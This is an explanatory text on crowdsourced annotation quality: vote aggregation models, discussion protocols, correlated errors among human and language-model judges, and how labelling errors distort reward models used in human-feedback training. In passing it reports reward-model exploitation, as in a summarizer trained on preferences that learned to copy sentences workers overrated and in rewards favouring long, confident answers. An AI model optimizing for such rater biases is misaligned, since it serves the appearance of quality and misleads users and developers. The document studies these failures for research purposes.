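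Skilled workers may need still more freedom. The 2015 edition of the *Soylent* paper acknowledges that Find–Fix–Verify makes it hard for highly skilled workers to make large changes. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues offer an alternative in which paid experts work on linked tasks and hand results to one another, while software manages the sequence and can change the team's structure. An AI developer who hires specialists could do something similar, for example by letting the chemist who scores an answer ask the rubric's writer what a criterion means.

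## What voting, worker models and discussion can correct

When requesters cannot prevent errors, they can have several people do the same step and combine the answers. This removes most random errors. Shared errors are harder to remove, because the workers who make them can outvote those who don't.

### Majority voting

Suppose that five workers each check whether an answer to a search question is right, and each gives the correct verdict 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them are correct is

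10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which three or which four workers are correct.

Now suppose that average accuracy is still 70%, but workers are 80% accurate on four fifths of the items and only 30% accurate on the rest. Most workers share a misconception about the harder items, perhaps because they rely on lists arranged by date of writing. The majority is correct on 94.2% of the ordinary items and 16.3% of the harder ones, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.942 + 0.2 × 0.163 = 0.786, or 79%.

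| Workers | 70% accuracy on every item | Misconception about a fifth of the items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 13 | 94% | 81% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 80% |

With the misconception, accuracy peaks at just under 81% and then falls to 80%, because extra votes make the correct verdict less likely to win by luck on a harder item.

With the misconception, about 11% of unanimous verdicts from five workers would be wrong, compared with 1.4% if the workers were 70% accurate on every item.

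Majority voting can correct far fewer errors than it would if raters erred independently. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people on Prolific judged whether sentences written by an AI system were accurate. Individual ratings were correct 75.1% of the time, and majority votes, with about 5.5 ratings per sentence, were correct 80.6% of the time. A majority vote of five independent raters with the same chance of error on every sentence would have been correct about 90% of the time. Some sentences were evidently much harder than others, or misled many people in the same way.

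### Estimating each worker's accuracy

A simple majority gives every worker one vote. If the requester knows each worker's accuracy p on yes-or-no questions, weighting each vote by log(p / (1 − p)) is better. A worker who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.9, and one who is right 80% of the time gets 1.4, so one 95% worker can narrowly outvote two 80% workers.

Requesters often have too few gold questions to measure these accuracies. The Dawid–Skene model estimates the workers' accuracies and the correct labels together. Kashima and colleagues recount that Dawid and Skene developed it in 1979 to get more reliable diagnoses from the opinions of several doctors.

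The model assumes that each item has a true label that nobody observes. Each worker has a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of every possible answer for every true label. One worker might accept 95% of good answers but also 40% of bad ones, while another rejects too much. The model uses these quantities:

- π(k) is the share of items whose true label is k.
- C_w(k, l) is the probability that worker w answers l when the true label is k.
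- q_i(k) is the estimated probability that item i has the true label k.

The calculation usually starts by setting q_i(k) to the share of workers who gave item i the label k. It then alternates between two steps.

1. Estimate the workers from the labels. C_w(k, l) is the sum of q_i(k) over the items that worker w labelled l, divided by the sum of q_i(k) over all the items that worker w labelled. π(k) is the average of q_i(k) over all items.
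2. Estimate the labels from the workers. q_i(k) = π(k) × [product of C_w(k, l_iw) over the workers w who labelled item i] / Z_i, where l_iw is the answer that worker w gave and Z_i makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that workers A, B and C decide whether to accept four answers to search questions:

| Answer | A | B | C | Share who accept | Probability that the answer is good, after one round |
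|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept | Accept | Accept | 100% | 98% |
| 2 | Accept | Accept | Reject | 67% | 93% |
| 3 | Reject | Reject | Reject | 0% | 2% |
| 4 | Reject | Reject | Accept | 33% | 7% |

The starting probabilities give an expected 1 + 0.67 + 0 + 0.33 = 2 good answers. Worker A accepted answers 1 and 2, so A's estimated chance of accepting a good answer is (1 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.83. B's is the same. C accepted answers 1 and 4, which gives (1 + 0.33) / 2 = 0.67. The same method gives estimated chances of rejecting a bad answer of 0.83 for A, 0.83 for B and 0.67 for C.

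In the second step, the two possibilities for answer 2 have these weights:

Good: 0.5 × 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.33 = 0.116

Bad: 0.5 × 0.17 × 0.17 × 0.67 = 0.009

The probability that answer 2 is good is therefore 0.116 / (0.116 + 0.009), or 93%. Repeating the first step with the new probabilities raises the estimates for A and B to 95% and lowers C's to 53%, which is little better than guessing.

The calculation repeats until the numbers stop changing, but they may settle on a poor solution. *Online Crowdsourcing* (2015) notes that the original procedure guarantees only reaching a point where small changes bring no improvement. Good initial values help, and *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human gold labels to set them.

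The model also needs enough answers from each worker. With seven possible labels, each worker's confusion matrix has 42 numbers to estimate, and a worker who stays for one afternoon may not answer 42 questions. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites studies in which a simple majority vote did better than complex models when 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators labelled each item. A small team of vetted specialists may be too small to provide that many labels per item, but each member labels many items, so their confusion matrices are easier to estimate.

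### Items that differ in difficulty

The basic model treats all items with the same true label as equally difficult. In 2009, Whitehill and colleagues proposed a model called GLAD, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on both the worker and the item:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

Here α is the worker's ability, and β is a positive number that is larger for easier items. A worker with α = 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 55% of the time when β is 0.1. An error on a hard item therefore counts less against a worker than an error on an easy one.

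GLAD describes each worker with one number instead of a matrix. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that this makes it simpler than the Dawid–Skene model but unable to represent a worker who errs mostly in one direction. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (Kurve, Miller and Kesidis, 2013) uses the difference between a worker's skill and an item's difficulty instead of a product. In this model, an honest worker picks an answer at random when a question is far too hard.

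Neither version can represent the items in the voting example on which workers are right 30% of the time. In GLAD, a worker with positive ability is right at least half the time on any yes-or-no question, however hard, while a worker with negative ability is wrong more often than right on every item. The model therefore cannot represent capable workers who are usually misled by one kind of question.

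### When agreement comes from a shared error

The workers' verdicts on the four answers in the worked round have another possible explanation. Suppose that A and B check first novels against a list arranged by date of writing, while C checks dates of publication. For answers 1 and 3, both methods give the same verdict. Answer 2 names the first novel the author wrote and answer 4 names the first one published, so C is correct about all four. The verdicts are the same as before, so the model still gives A and B 95% and C 53%, which counts the shared error as the truth and rates the only accurate worker as a guesser.

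Kurve and colleagues describe skilled workers as those who tend to agree with one another, and unskilled workers as those who answer more or less arbitrarily. Their methods were most useful when a large unskilled crowd included a few skilled workers. But workers who share a misconception also agree with one another, so a model that identifies skill by agreement can mistake them for skilled workers.

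The Dawid–Skene model assumes that workers' errors are independent once the true label is known. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) shows that the model has mathematical guarantees when its assumptions hold but can do worse when they don't. Majority voting is less sensitive to violations of these assumptions. It would also get answers 2 and 4 wrong, but it would not reduce C's influence on later questions.

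Gold questions can reveal the misconception if the two methods lead to different verdicts on some of them. If A and B each get half of the gold questions right and C gets 95%, their votes have weights of 0, 0 and 2.9, so C's vote decides.

### Accuracy that changes over time

The Dawid–Skene model also assumes that a worker's accuracy stays the same, but accuracy changes as workers learn and tire. If a worker improves from 60% to 90%, the model might estimate their accuracy at about 75% for the whole job. It would then give too much weight to their early answers and too little to their later ones.

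*A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (2024) reports that workers' overall accuracy on a commercial platform sometimes differed from their accuracy on individual sets of tasks by more than 50 percentage points. Luck or an unusually hard set could explain part of this, but the researchers conclude that one overall accuracy figure per worker is inadequate.

A simple way to follow a changing worker is to update the estimate after every answer:

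new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λx

Here x is 1 if the latest answer was correct and 0 if it was not, and λ sets how quickly old answers lose weight in the estimate. With λ = 0.05, the estimate reflects half of a sudden change after about 14 answers. But even if a worker's accuracy stays at 80%, the estimate will typically be off by about 6 percentage points. With λ = 0.01, that error falls to about 3 points, but the estimate takes 69 answers to reflect half of the change. If one question in ten is a gold question, a worker must answer 690 questions to provide those 69 answers.

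*Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd* (2019) presents a model in which the quality of a worker's labels rises and falls with attention, in different patterns for experts, ordinary workers and people who don't try. The model combined labels more accurately than other methods on three real datasets and one partly artificial one. *A Light-weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a method that updates its estimates as labels arrive. The researchers prove that the estimate of a worker's quality converges, a result that is more useful for workers whose quality is stable than for those who are still learning.

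*Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) presents a model that estimates, for each task, the range of completion times within which an honest worker is likely to give a good answer. The model treats each worker's accuracy as fixed, though the researchers suggest letting it change as an extension.

Any model of changing accuracy needs a long record of each worker's answers, in the order they were given, and some way to judge them other than the worker's own verdicts. The items must also be in random order, as in any comparison of early and late work. A model that relies on other workers' answers can detect one person who becomes more lenient, but not a whole team that becomes more lenient together. A team of specialists who regularly discuss their standards therefore still needs gold questions.

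### Why discussion can correct what voting cannot

Voting counts workers' answers but not their reasons. In the earlier example, the majority of five workers is correct on only 16% of the harder items, but at least one worker is correct on 83% of them. If that worker can explain that the question asks for the first novel published, the others may recognise their mistake.

Suppose that two workers answer a yes-or-no question alone, discuss it if they disagree, and then settle on one answer. Their accuracy is

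p² + 2p(1 − p)w

where p is the accuracy of each worker alone, and w is the chance that the correct side wins the discussion. With p = 0.7 and w = 0.5, accuracy stays at 70%. If the correct side wins 80% of the discussions, accuracy rises to 83%, but if it wins only 30%, accuracy falls to 62%. Discussion therefore helps only when correct answers are easier to defend than incorrect ones.

Discussing only the items on which two workers disagree saves money but misses the errors they both make. In the example with the misconception, two workers would disagree on 34% of items and both be wrong on 13%, so even perfect discussions could not raise accuracy above 87%.

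### Arguing over disputed answers

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) pairs workers who disagree and lets them argue in a chat window. Workers first pass a form of gated instruction and answer every question alone. They also learn what makes a good argument. In pilot tests, arguments that referred to the instructions were more persuasive, so the researchers divided the instructions into five short, named rules that workers could cite.

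The first experiment compared Cicero with MicroTalk, an earlier system in which a worker reads one written counterargument and can then change their answer. It used 23 difficult questions about whether a sentence states that a person lived in a place.

| | Cicero | MicroTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 38, in three batches | 12 |
| Gain in workers' average accuracy | 16.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Average working time per discussion or counterargument | 225 seconds | 14 seconds |
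| Pay per discussion or counterargument | $0.50 | $0.05 |

The difference in gains was statistically significant (p = 0.014), but the test may overstate the certainty because one good argument could spread from worker to worker, so results within a batch were not independent. Cicero's workers also answered only seven or eight questions each, compared with 23 in the other group, which may have left them more willing to think about each one.

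Cicero's workers averaged 7.7 discussions, about one per question, so discussion added about 50 cents per worker for each question, compared with less than 4 cents for MicroTalk. Part of the 50 cents paid workers to wait for a partner to reply. But collecting more votes is not a good alternative for such hard questions. Chen and colleagues report that when workers don't argue, majority voting and models like Dawid–Skene level off at about 65% accuracy on similar questions.

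The second experiment used a word puzzle based on the game Codenames. Workers had to choose a word related to at least one of the positive clues and to none of the negative ones. For example, if the positive clues are "suit" and "tie" and the negative clues are "corporation" and "speed", "card" is a better choice than "business" or "knot". Each real question had about seven to ten possible words, too many for workers to write counterarguments to each in advance.

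Among 12 workers who answered seven questions, average accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8% after discussion, equivalent to going from 56 to 83 correct answers out of 84. Discussions took about two minutes, and each worker earned 50 cents for taking part plus 25 cents for ending with the correct answer. There was no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from a second look at the question. The researchers had also chosen puzzles with one answer that expert testers agreed was best, which makes a persuasive correct argument more likely.

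Transcripts suggest that workers changed their answers mostly because of their partners' arguments. For the questions about where people lived, a partner's argument prompted 79% of changes and a better understanding of the rules prompted 18%. For the word puzzle, the figures were 55% and 17%, and most of the remaining changes came from agreeing on what a word meant. Workers who had taken part in discussions also did slightly better on later questions they answered alone, but the differences were not significant.

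Chen and colleagues recommend discussion for high-stakes decisions and for difficult questions used to test machine learning systems. For training data, they suggest that a larger number of less accurate labels may be better value.

### Working in pairs

*Working in Pairs* tested discussion on simpler tasks. Mechanical Turk workers identified dogs as Siberian huskies or malamutes, read number plates, or transcribed five-second recordings. Everyone did four tasks alone and two with a partner; some did the paired tasks first and others did them last. In a paired task, both workers answered alone, chatted for up to two minutes, and could then change their answers.

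Workers made significantly fewer errors with a partner in all three tasks. For the dog images, the researchers also combined several workers' answers by majority vote. When people worked alone, the majority was wrong on about 20% of images, and adding votes did not reduce this. With discussion, it was wrong on about 10%. This matches the voting example, where people who share a misconception keep winning the vote until somebody persuades them they are wrong.

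Knowing they would have a partner made workers spend longer on their first answers to the dog questions, 21 seconds instead of 16. But first answers were significantly better only for the recordings. Most of the improvement came after the discussion. No group took a second look alone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of talking from the effect of reconsidering.

Workers earned 60 cents for the six tasks, in whichever order they did them, plus 10 cents for each correct answer. Because the 60 cents was fixed, it does not account for the extra time that discussion takes. A two-minute chat takes over seven times as long as labelling a dog alone, and new arrivals also had to wait up to three minutes for a partner. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) lists real-time discussion among the methods that are difficult to build into a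 crowdsourcing platform. Specialists on a long contract are easier to bring together, but each minute of their time costs more.

### When the confident worker is wrong

A worker who is wrong but confident may persuade a partner who is right but unsure. Kashima and colleagues note that many workers are overconfident. They also cite an experiment by Duan and others in which working with people who had different perspectives did not necessarily reduce bias. Average gains like those in the two discussion studies can hide such cases when discussion helps more people than it misleads.

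Both studies collected everyone's answers before the discussion, which is a sensible precaution. A requester who keeps those first answers can use gold questions that workers disagreed on to estimate w, the chance that the correct side wins. If w is below 0.5, discussion is making the answers worse. Specialists may be especially likely to defer to a senior colleague, so hiding names and job titles and asking for a rule or source to support each claim could help.

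Workers' answers are less independent after a discussion. Ten workers in five pairs may have reached only five separate conclusions, so a requester who combines their final answers should count two partners who agree as roughly one vote.

### Adding votes from language models

Language models can supply extra votes cheaply, but these votes are useful only if the models make different mistakes from one another and from people. For numerical scores, the expected squared error of an average is

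b² + V × [1 + (k − 1)γ] / k

Here b is the bias that all the judges share, V is the variance of each judge's remaining error, k is the number of judges, and γ is the correlation between their remaining errors. With γ = 0.5, averaging ten judges reduces the variance only as much as 1.8 independent judges would, and no number of judges can reduce it more than two independent ones would. Adding judges does not reduce b. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) uses this kind of breakdown to work out when language models estimate a group's views better than human annotators do.

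Language models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, and found that this happened more often when the models were accurate or came from the same developer. More accurate models may therefore be less useful as checks on one another, though some of the agreement may come from wrong answers that are close to correct.

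People can add some of the missing variety. In *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025), groups that combined people with strong language models outperformed groups of strong models alone. But human and model errors are not fully independent either. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) assumes that ambiguous tasks cause similar errors in both, so it uses human errors to estimate how many of a model's errors come from the task. Workers who secretly use a chatbot would also make the two sets of errors more alike.

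Some newer methods for combining labels are designed to account for shared errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) adds a measure of dependence between pairs of judges, and *JABER* (2026) jointly estimates whether a label is correct and any lasting bias the judges share. Votes alone may not show whether agreement comes from the truth or from a common error, so these models have the same problem as the Dawid–Skene model in the example with A, B and C. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes that even a small number of labels with known answers can help.

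Another approach is to use people only where the model is unsure. In Jain, Bridgers and colleagues' study, the AI system judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, better than the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using human verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, which probably makes the result slightly optimistic, but accuracy improved at a range of thresholds.

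The approach barely helped in a broader test. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, combined answers from the language model GPT-5-mini and Prolific workers on questions that ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception. The model alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the combination 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it could have raised accuracy to about 78%. But the model's confidence was about the same for wrong answers as for right ones. On the questions where its confidence was lowest, people got 28.4% right and the model got 37.7%. Subject specialists would probably have done better, but the study did not test them.

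Showing workers the model's answer makes their errors less independent. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), workers labelled quotations, some with suggestions from GPT-4. When they saw the suggestions, at least three of five workers chose between 81% and 87% of the suggested labels, much more than without them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues found that people relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and quotations from sources worked better, and raised the accuracy of the combined human and AI ratings from 89.3% to 91.3%.

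## Collecting human feedback to train AI systems

AI developers usually collect human feedback through a pipeline. Suppose that a developer wants a reward model for answers to search questions and hires workers to compare pairs of answers. Errors can enter at every stage:

| Stage | What happens | Errors that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and testing | The developer or a vendor chooses workers, often with a test | The test favours people who share the developer's misconceptions |
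| Writing guidelines | The developer explains what makes one answer better | Many workers misread an unclear rule in the same way |
| Calibration | Workers practise on the same pairs and see how the developer judged them | Workers copy the developer's mistakes |
| Comparing or scoring | Workers pick the better answer or score each one | Workers click the wrong answer, get tired, or favour long and confident answers |
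| Review | Reviewers correct or remove labels | Reviewers approve errors they share, or remove honest disagreement |
| Training the reward model | Software fits rewards that predict the labels | The reward model inherits earlier errors and applies them to new answers |

These errors are hard to detect. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that preference data often have no correct labels to check against, and that it is unclear how label quality affects the finished AI system.

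### What errors do to a reward model

The usual formula for predicting which output people will prefer is called the Bradley–Terry model. Developers can also use it to turn preferences into rewards:

r₁ − r₂ = log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of people who prefer output 1, and r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two outputs. If 80% of people prefer output 1, its reward is 1.39 points higher.

Now suppose that workers record the wrong choice on a random share e of pairs. A label favours output 1 if the worker prefers it and records this correctly, or prefers output 2 and records this wrongly:

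observed p = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

With e = 0.2, the results are:

| People who prefer output 1 | Labels that favour output 1 | True difference in reward | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 77% | 2.94 | 1.21 |

The outputs stay in the same order as long as the error rate e is below 0.5, but the estimated differences between them shrink, and large differences shrink most. More labels make the estimates more precise but don't correct this shrinkage. When two outputs are close in quality, the developer also needs about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels to detect the difference as reliably, or about 2.8 times as many when e is 0.2.

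An error rate of 20% is plausible when people compare AI responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of responses, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If their preferences were fixed but they recorded the wrong one 20% of the time, their answers would match at that rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. With so few comparisons, error rates from about 12% to 31% would also fit. Some mismatches may instead have occurred because people changed their minds or switched to the "about the same" option.

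Random errors can still distort what a reward model learns if workers make them more often when judging some qualities than others. Suppose that 90% of people prefer a clearly written answer to a clumsy one, and 90% prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. If workers make errors on 10% of the clarity comparisons and 30% of the correctness comparisons, the measured preferences, in log-odds, are 1.52 for clarity and 0.66 for correctness. The reward model would then give clarity more than twice as much weight as correctness, and it may score a clear but wrong answer above a clumsy but correct one.

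Errors that workers share can reverse the order of two answers. Suppose that a short answer naming *Solar Lottery* deserves a reward one point higher than a long, fluent answer naming *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* If workers overrate the second answer by 1.5 points because of its length and fluency, it leads by half a point, and only 38% of labels favour the correct answer. Collecting more labels would not correct this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists preferences for length and for confident wording among the common sources of error in preference data.

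### How OpenAI trained its early labelers

In an early project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers first asked workers to score outputs from 1 to 10. Good workers used the scale differently from one another, and scores drifted as workers got used to the model's changing outputs. The researchers switched to comparisons, which avoid some of these problems because a worker who scores everything generously can still rank two outputs correctly.

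Comparisons did not prevent shared errors. The workers on that project liked summaries that copied sentences from the original text, and the trained model copied heavily. Workers rated its summaries highly, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to prevent this by training workers to judge summaries of Reddit posts as the researchers did:

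1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few workers and then wrote the instructions.
2. New workers did paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs, they saw at once which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers could continue.
3. In the main job, workers wrote down what they understood from each summary before they saw the original post. This exposed ambiguities that they might have missed after reading the post.
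4. About 10–20% of each worker's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare workers and show them where they disagreed.

The researchers paid workers by the hour, answered their questions in a chat room and held video calls about difficult cases. They also included comparisons between summaries from the same two sources in most batches, to check whether the workers' standards were shifting. Each source's share of wins stayed roughly constant.

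On one set of comparisons, workers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Across the training data, workers agreed with one another 72% of the time. A majority vote of three workers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

That increase looks small partly because the researchers' own judgements were noisy. Two people who each choose the better summary 83% of the time, with independent errors, will agree on about 72% of pairs. A majority vote of three such people would be right 92% of the time but would agree with an equally noisy researcher on only 78% of pairs. The figures are therefore consistent with largely independent errors, though workers and researchers could still have shared some.

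Researchers who discussed their comparisons agreed about 95% of the time, but by then their judgements were no longer independent.

Summary length may have been one shared influence. The trained models' summaries were longer than the human-written ones they were compared with. When the researchers adjusted for length, the models' win rate fell by about 5 percentage points, although the larger model still won about 65% of comparisons. Longer summaries may also contain more useful information, so the 5-point drop may not be entirely due to error.

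For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues needed judgements on a much wider range of tasks, some of which involved offensive or harmful text. They hired about 40 contractors after a screening test in which candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked outputs and wrote responses to sensitive requests. The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written responses, but did not apply these cutoffs strictly. They also considered which topics and cultural groups each candidate felt able to judge.

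The selected workers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group who had not taken the test. The difference may have arisen because the groups judged pairs of different difficulty. The test also aimed to find people who noticed harmful content, and such people may disagree more about borderline cases.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how far their results depended on particular workers by dividing their labelers into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of workers in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of workers in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. Most of what the models learned therefore also applied to workers outside the training groups. The result is weaker evidence about the wider public, because the same researchers had selected and instructed all of these workers.

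The instructions changed during the project. Those for labelling the training data put helpfulness first, while those for the final evaluations put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A worker could follow the first set perfectly and still prefer an output that a worker following the second set would reject.

Ouyang and colleagues saved time by asking workers to rank four to nine outputs at once. A ranking of nine outputs gives 36 pairs, and each output appears in eight of them, so a worker who misreads one output can mislabel up to eight pairs. The reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled the pairs into the dataset as separate examples, so they kept all pairs from a ranking together during training.

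### Specialists and the effect of filtering

Developers now recruit more specialists for this work. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited them. Workers needed a relevant degree to judge science answers, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in other languages. Three to five people compared each pair on a six-step scale and gave a reason in 10 to 50 words. They could use a search engine but not a language model.

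Wang and colleagues report very high agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, but they calculated it after filtering. For each pair, they kept only the three labels closest to one another, then removed pairs on which even those three differed widely. This kind of filtering raises agreement even among people with no skill. If five workers each toss a coin to choose between two answers, at least three must match, so the three closest labels will always agree perfectly.

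Labels without such filtering agree much less. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated a weighted kappa of 0.39 from all the original ratings in HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series, and 0.27 for another dataset, MultiPref. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports 0.71 for helpfulness scores after reviews and the removal of annotators who often disagreed with others. The two HelpSteer2 figures aren't fully comparable, because Zhang and colleagues measured agreement on preferences between two answers, but the gap shows that agreement after filtering is a poor guide to agreement in the original judgements.

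Removing workers who often disagree with the others can remove the most accurate worker if the others share a misconception. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out labels from workers with lower agreement did not improve their reward model. Labels that workers were less confident in were less useful, but including them still improved the model.

Workers' rating habits can also differ between vendors. In HelpSteer3, workers from Scale AI usually called one answer clearly better, while those from Translated more often saw only a slight difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained people to make stronger judgements. Translated's questions, which were in other languages, may also have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers. A developer could test these explanations by having both vendors rate the same few hundred pairs of answers.

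### Disagreement about AI outputs

Zhang and colleagues found conflicting preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. They examined samples of these pairs and identified likely causes, often more than one per pair:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
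| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request with several sensible readings | 20% | 22% |
| Personal taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement reflects people's preferences and little comes from mistakes. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If one worker clicks at random and the two answers differ in length, the disagreement can look like a difference in taste. Repeating some comparisons without telling workers would help distinguish mistakes from differences in taste.

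Even typical workers may rate inconsistently. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the median annotator in the PRISM dataset gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar prompts they rated. In another dataset, the figure was about a third. But similar prompts can deserve different scores, so these figures probably overstate the inconsistency.

When workers have different tastes, a majority vote makes the preference look stronger than it is. If 60% of people prefer output 1, the true difference in reward is 0.41. A majority of five randomly chosen people will favour output 1 68% of the time, so a reward model trained on majority labels will learn a difference of 0.77. Random errors have the opposite effect and shrink the measured difference.

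Zhang and colleagues found that reward models scored one answer clearly higher than another even when people disagreed about which was better. On a five-point scale, a model trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores predicted an average difference of 1.57 points when workers agreed and 1.22 when they disagreed. The researchers then trained models on every worker's label to predict a range of rewards for each answer. These models were better at distinguishing pairs of answers that workers disagreed about from pairs they agreed about. A developer could use them to find questions on which an AI system should ask what the user wants.

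Whether to keep disagreement depends on why the developer asked people. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for workers. They can extend the developer's judgement to more cases, provide evidence about facts or public opinion, or decide as representatives of the public. Ouyang and colleagues' screening test suits the first role, since it selected people who agreed with the researchers. It would defeat the purpose of a public opinion survey by removing people with different views.

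Coyne recommends splitting a judgement into parts and handling each part according to the role annotators should play in it. For answers to search questions, specialists could check the facts, trained workers could apply the developer's rules about sources, and a sample of users could say how much detail they want. He argues for this design but does not test it experimentally.

### Do better instructions and training improve the reward model?

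The most direct evidence comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). The researchers started with a reward model that scored 71.0 on average across several benchmarks. The same annotators then labelled three different sets of pairs with increasing amounts of help:

| What annotators had | Gain in the reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task, the qualities a good answer needs, and guidelines for judging it | 1.1 |
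| The full procedure, with search engines and language models | 3.2 |

Reward models trained on the three sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the extra gain of 0.7 from notes and guidelines is uncertain. The gain from the full procedure is more convincing. Much of it may have come from checking facts, but the experiment did not separate the effects of search engines and language models.

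The same project shows that more data does not always help, since adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model. The researchers also swapped the preferred and rejected answers in pairs that had failed their checks, and training on these reversed pairs improved the model. Reversing random labels would not have made them useful, so many of the labels that failed the checks were probably wrong in a consistent direction.

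*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested worker training by randomly assigning participants to groups that received different instruction. Participants watched pairs of short routes in a computer game about a delivery vehicle and chose the better one. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained one for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. One group learned to judge a route by the points it had earned so far. Another learned to judge a route by how far it fell short of the best possible play, so a route heading for the destination could beat one that had collected more coins. A third group learned only the game.

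Training consisted of an explanation, a detailed example and practice with feedback. Each group had ten people, who each judged 50 pairs. Both trained groups followed their assigned standard significantly more closely than the untrained group. However, only the "best possible play" labels produced better learned rewards than the untrained group's labels. The "points so far" labels produced relatively poor rewards, so workers who follow the guidelines more closely do not always produce a better reward.

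When the researchers trained people on this game and tested them on a different one, only the "points so far" standard carried over. People who had learned the harder standard reported more trouble concentrating and applying it, and the researchers suspect these people were tired. A developer who trains specialists on one kind of output should therefore test them again before moving them to another kind.

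Although these results come from small groups and a simple game, they are better evidence about training than Markiewicz and colleagues' comparison of early and late labels, which had no control group.

### Feedback through rubrics

A specialist can also write a rubric and let other people or a language model apply it. If w is the weight of each criterion, and s is 1 when the output meets it and 0 when it does not, the reward is often a weighted average:

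reward = (sum of w × s) / (sum of w)

Rubrics can reduce random errors, since "cites a source" is easier to judge consistently than "is a good answer". But an error in the rubric affects every output scored with it. Suppose a rubric for the *Blade Runner* question gives 3 points for naming a novel by Philip K. Dick, 1 for the year of publication and 1 for a source. An answer that gives *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, its year and a source scores 5 out of 5, while the correct answer, *Solar Lottery*, scores 3 if given alone. The specialist forgot to require Dick's first published novel, so even careful graders would agree on these scores.

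Writing good criteria is difficult even for educated workers. A small group of PhD students annotated the data for *Omni-Reward* (2025), in which each comparison has its own written criteria. The researchers removed 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because annotators could not agree on which output was better.

Rubrics written by specialists are also scarce. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used language models to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, guided by a reference answer. This is cheaper than hiring specialists, but an error in the reference answer can affect several criteria at once.

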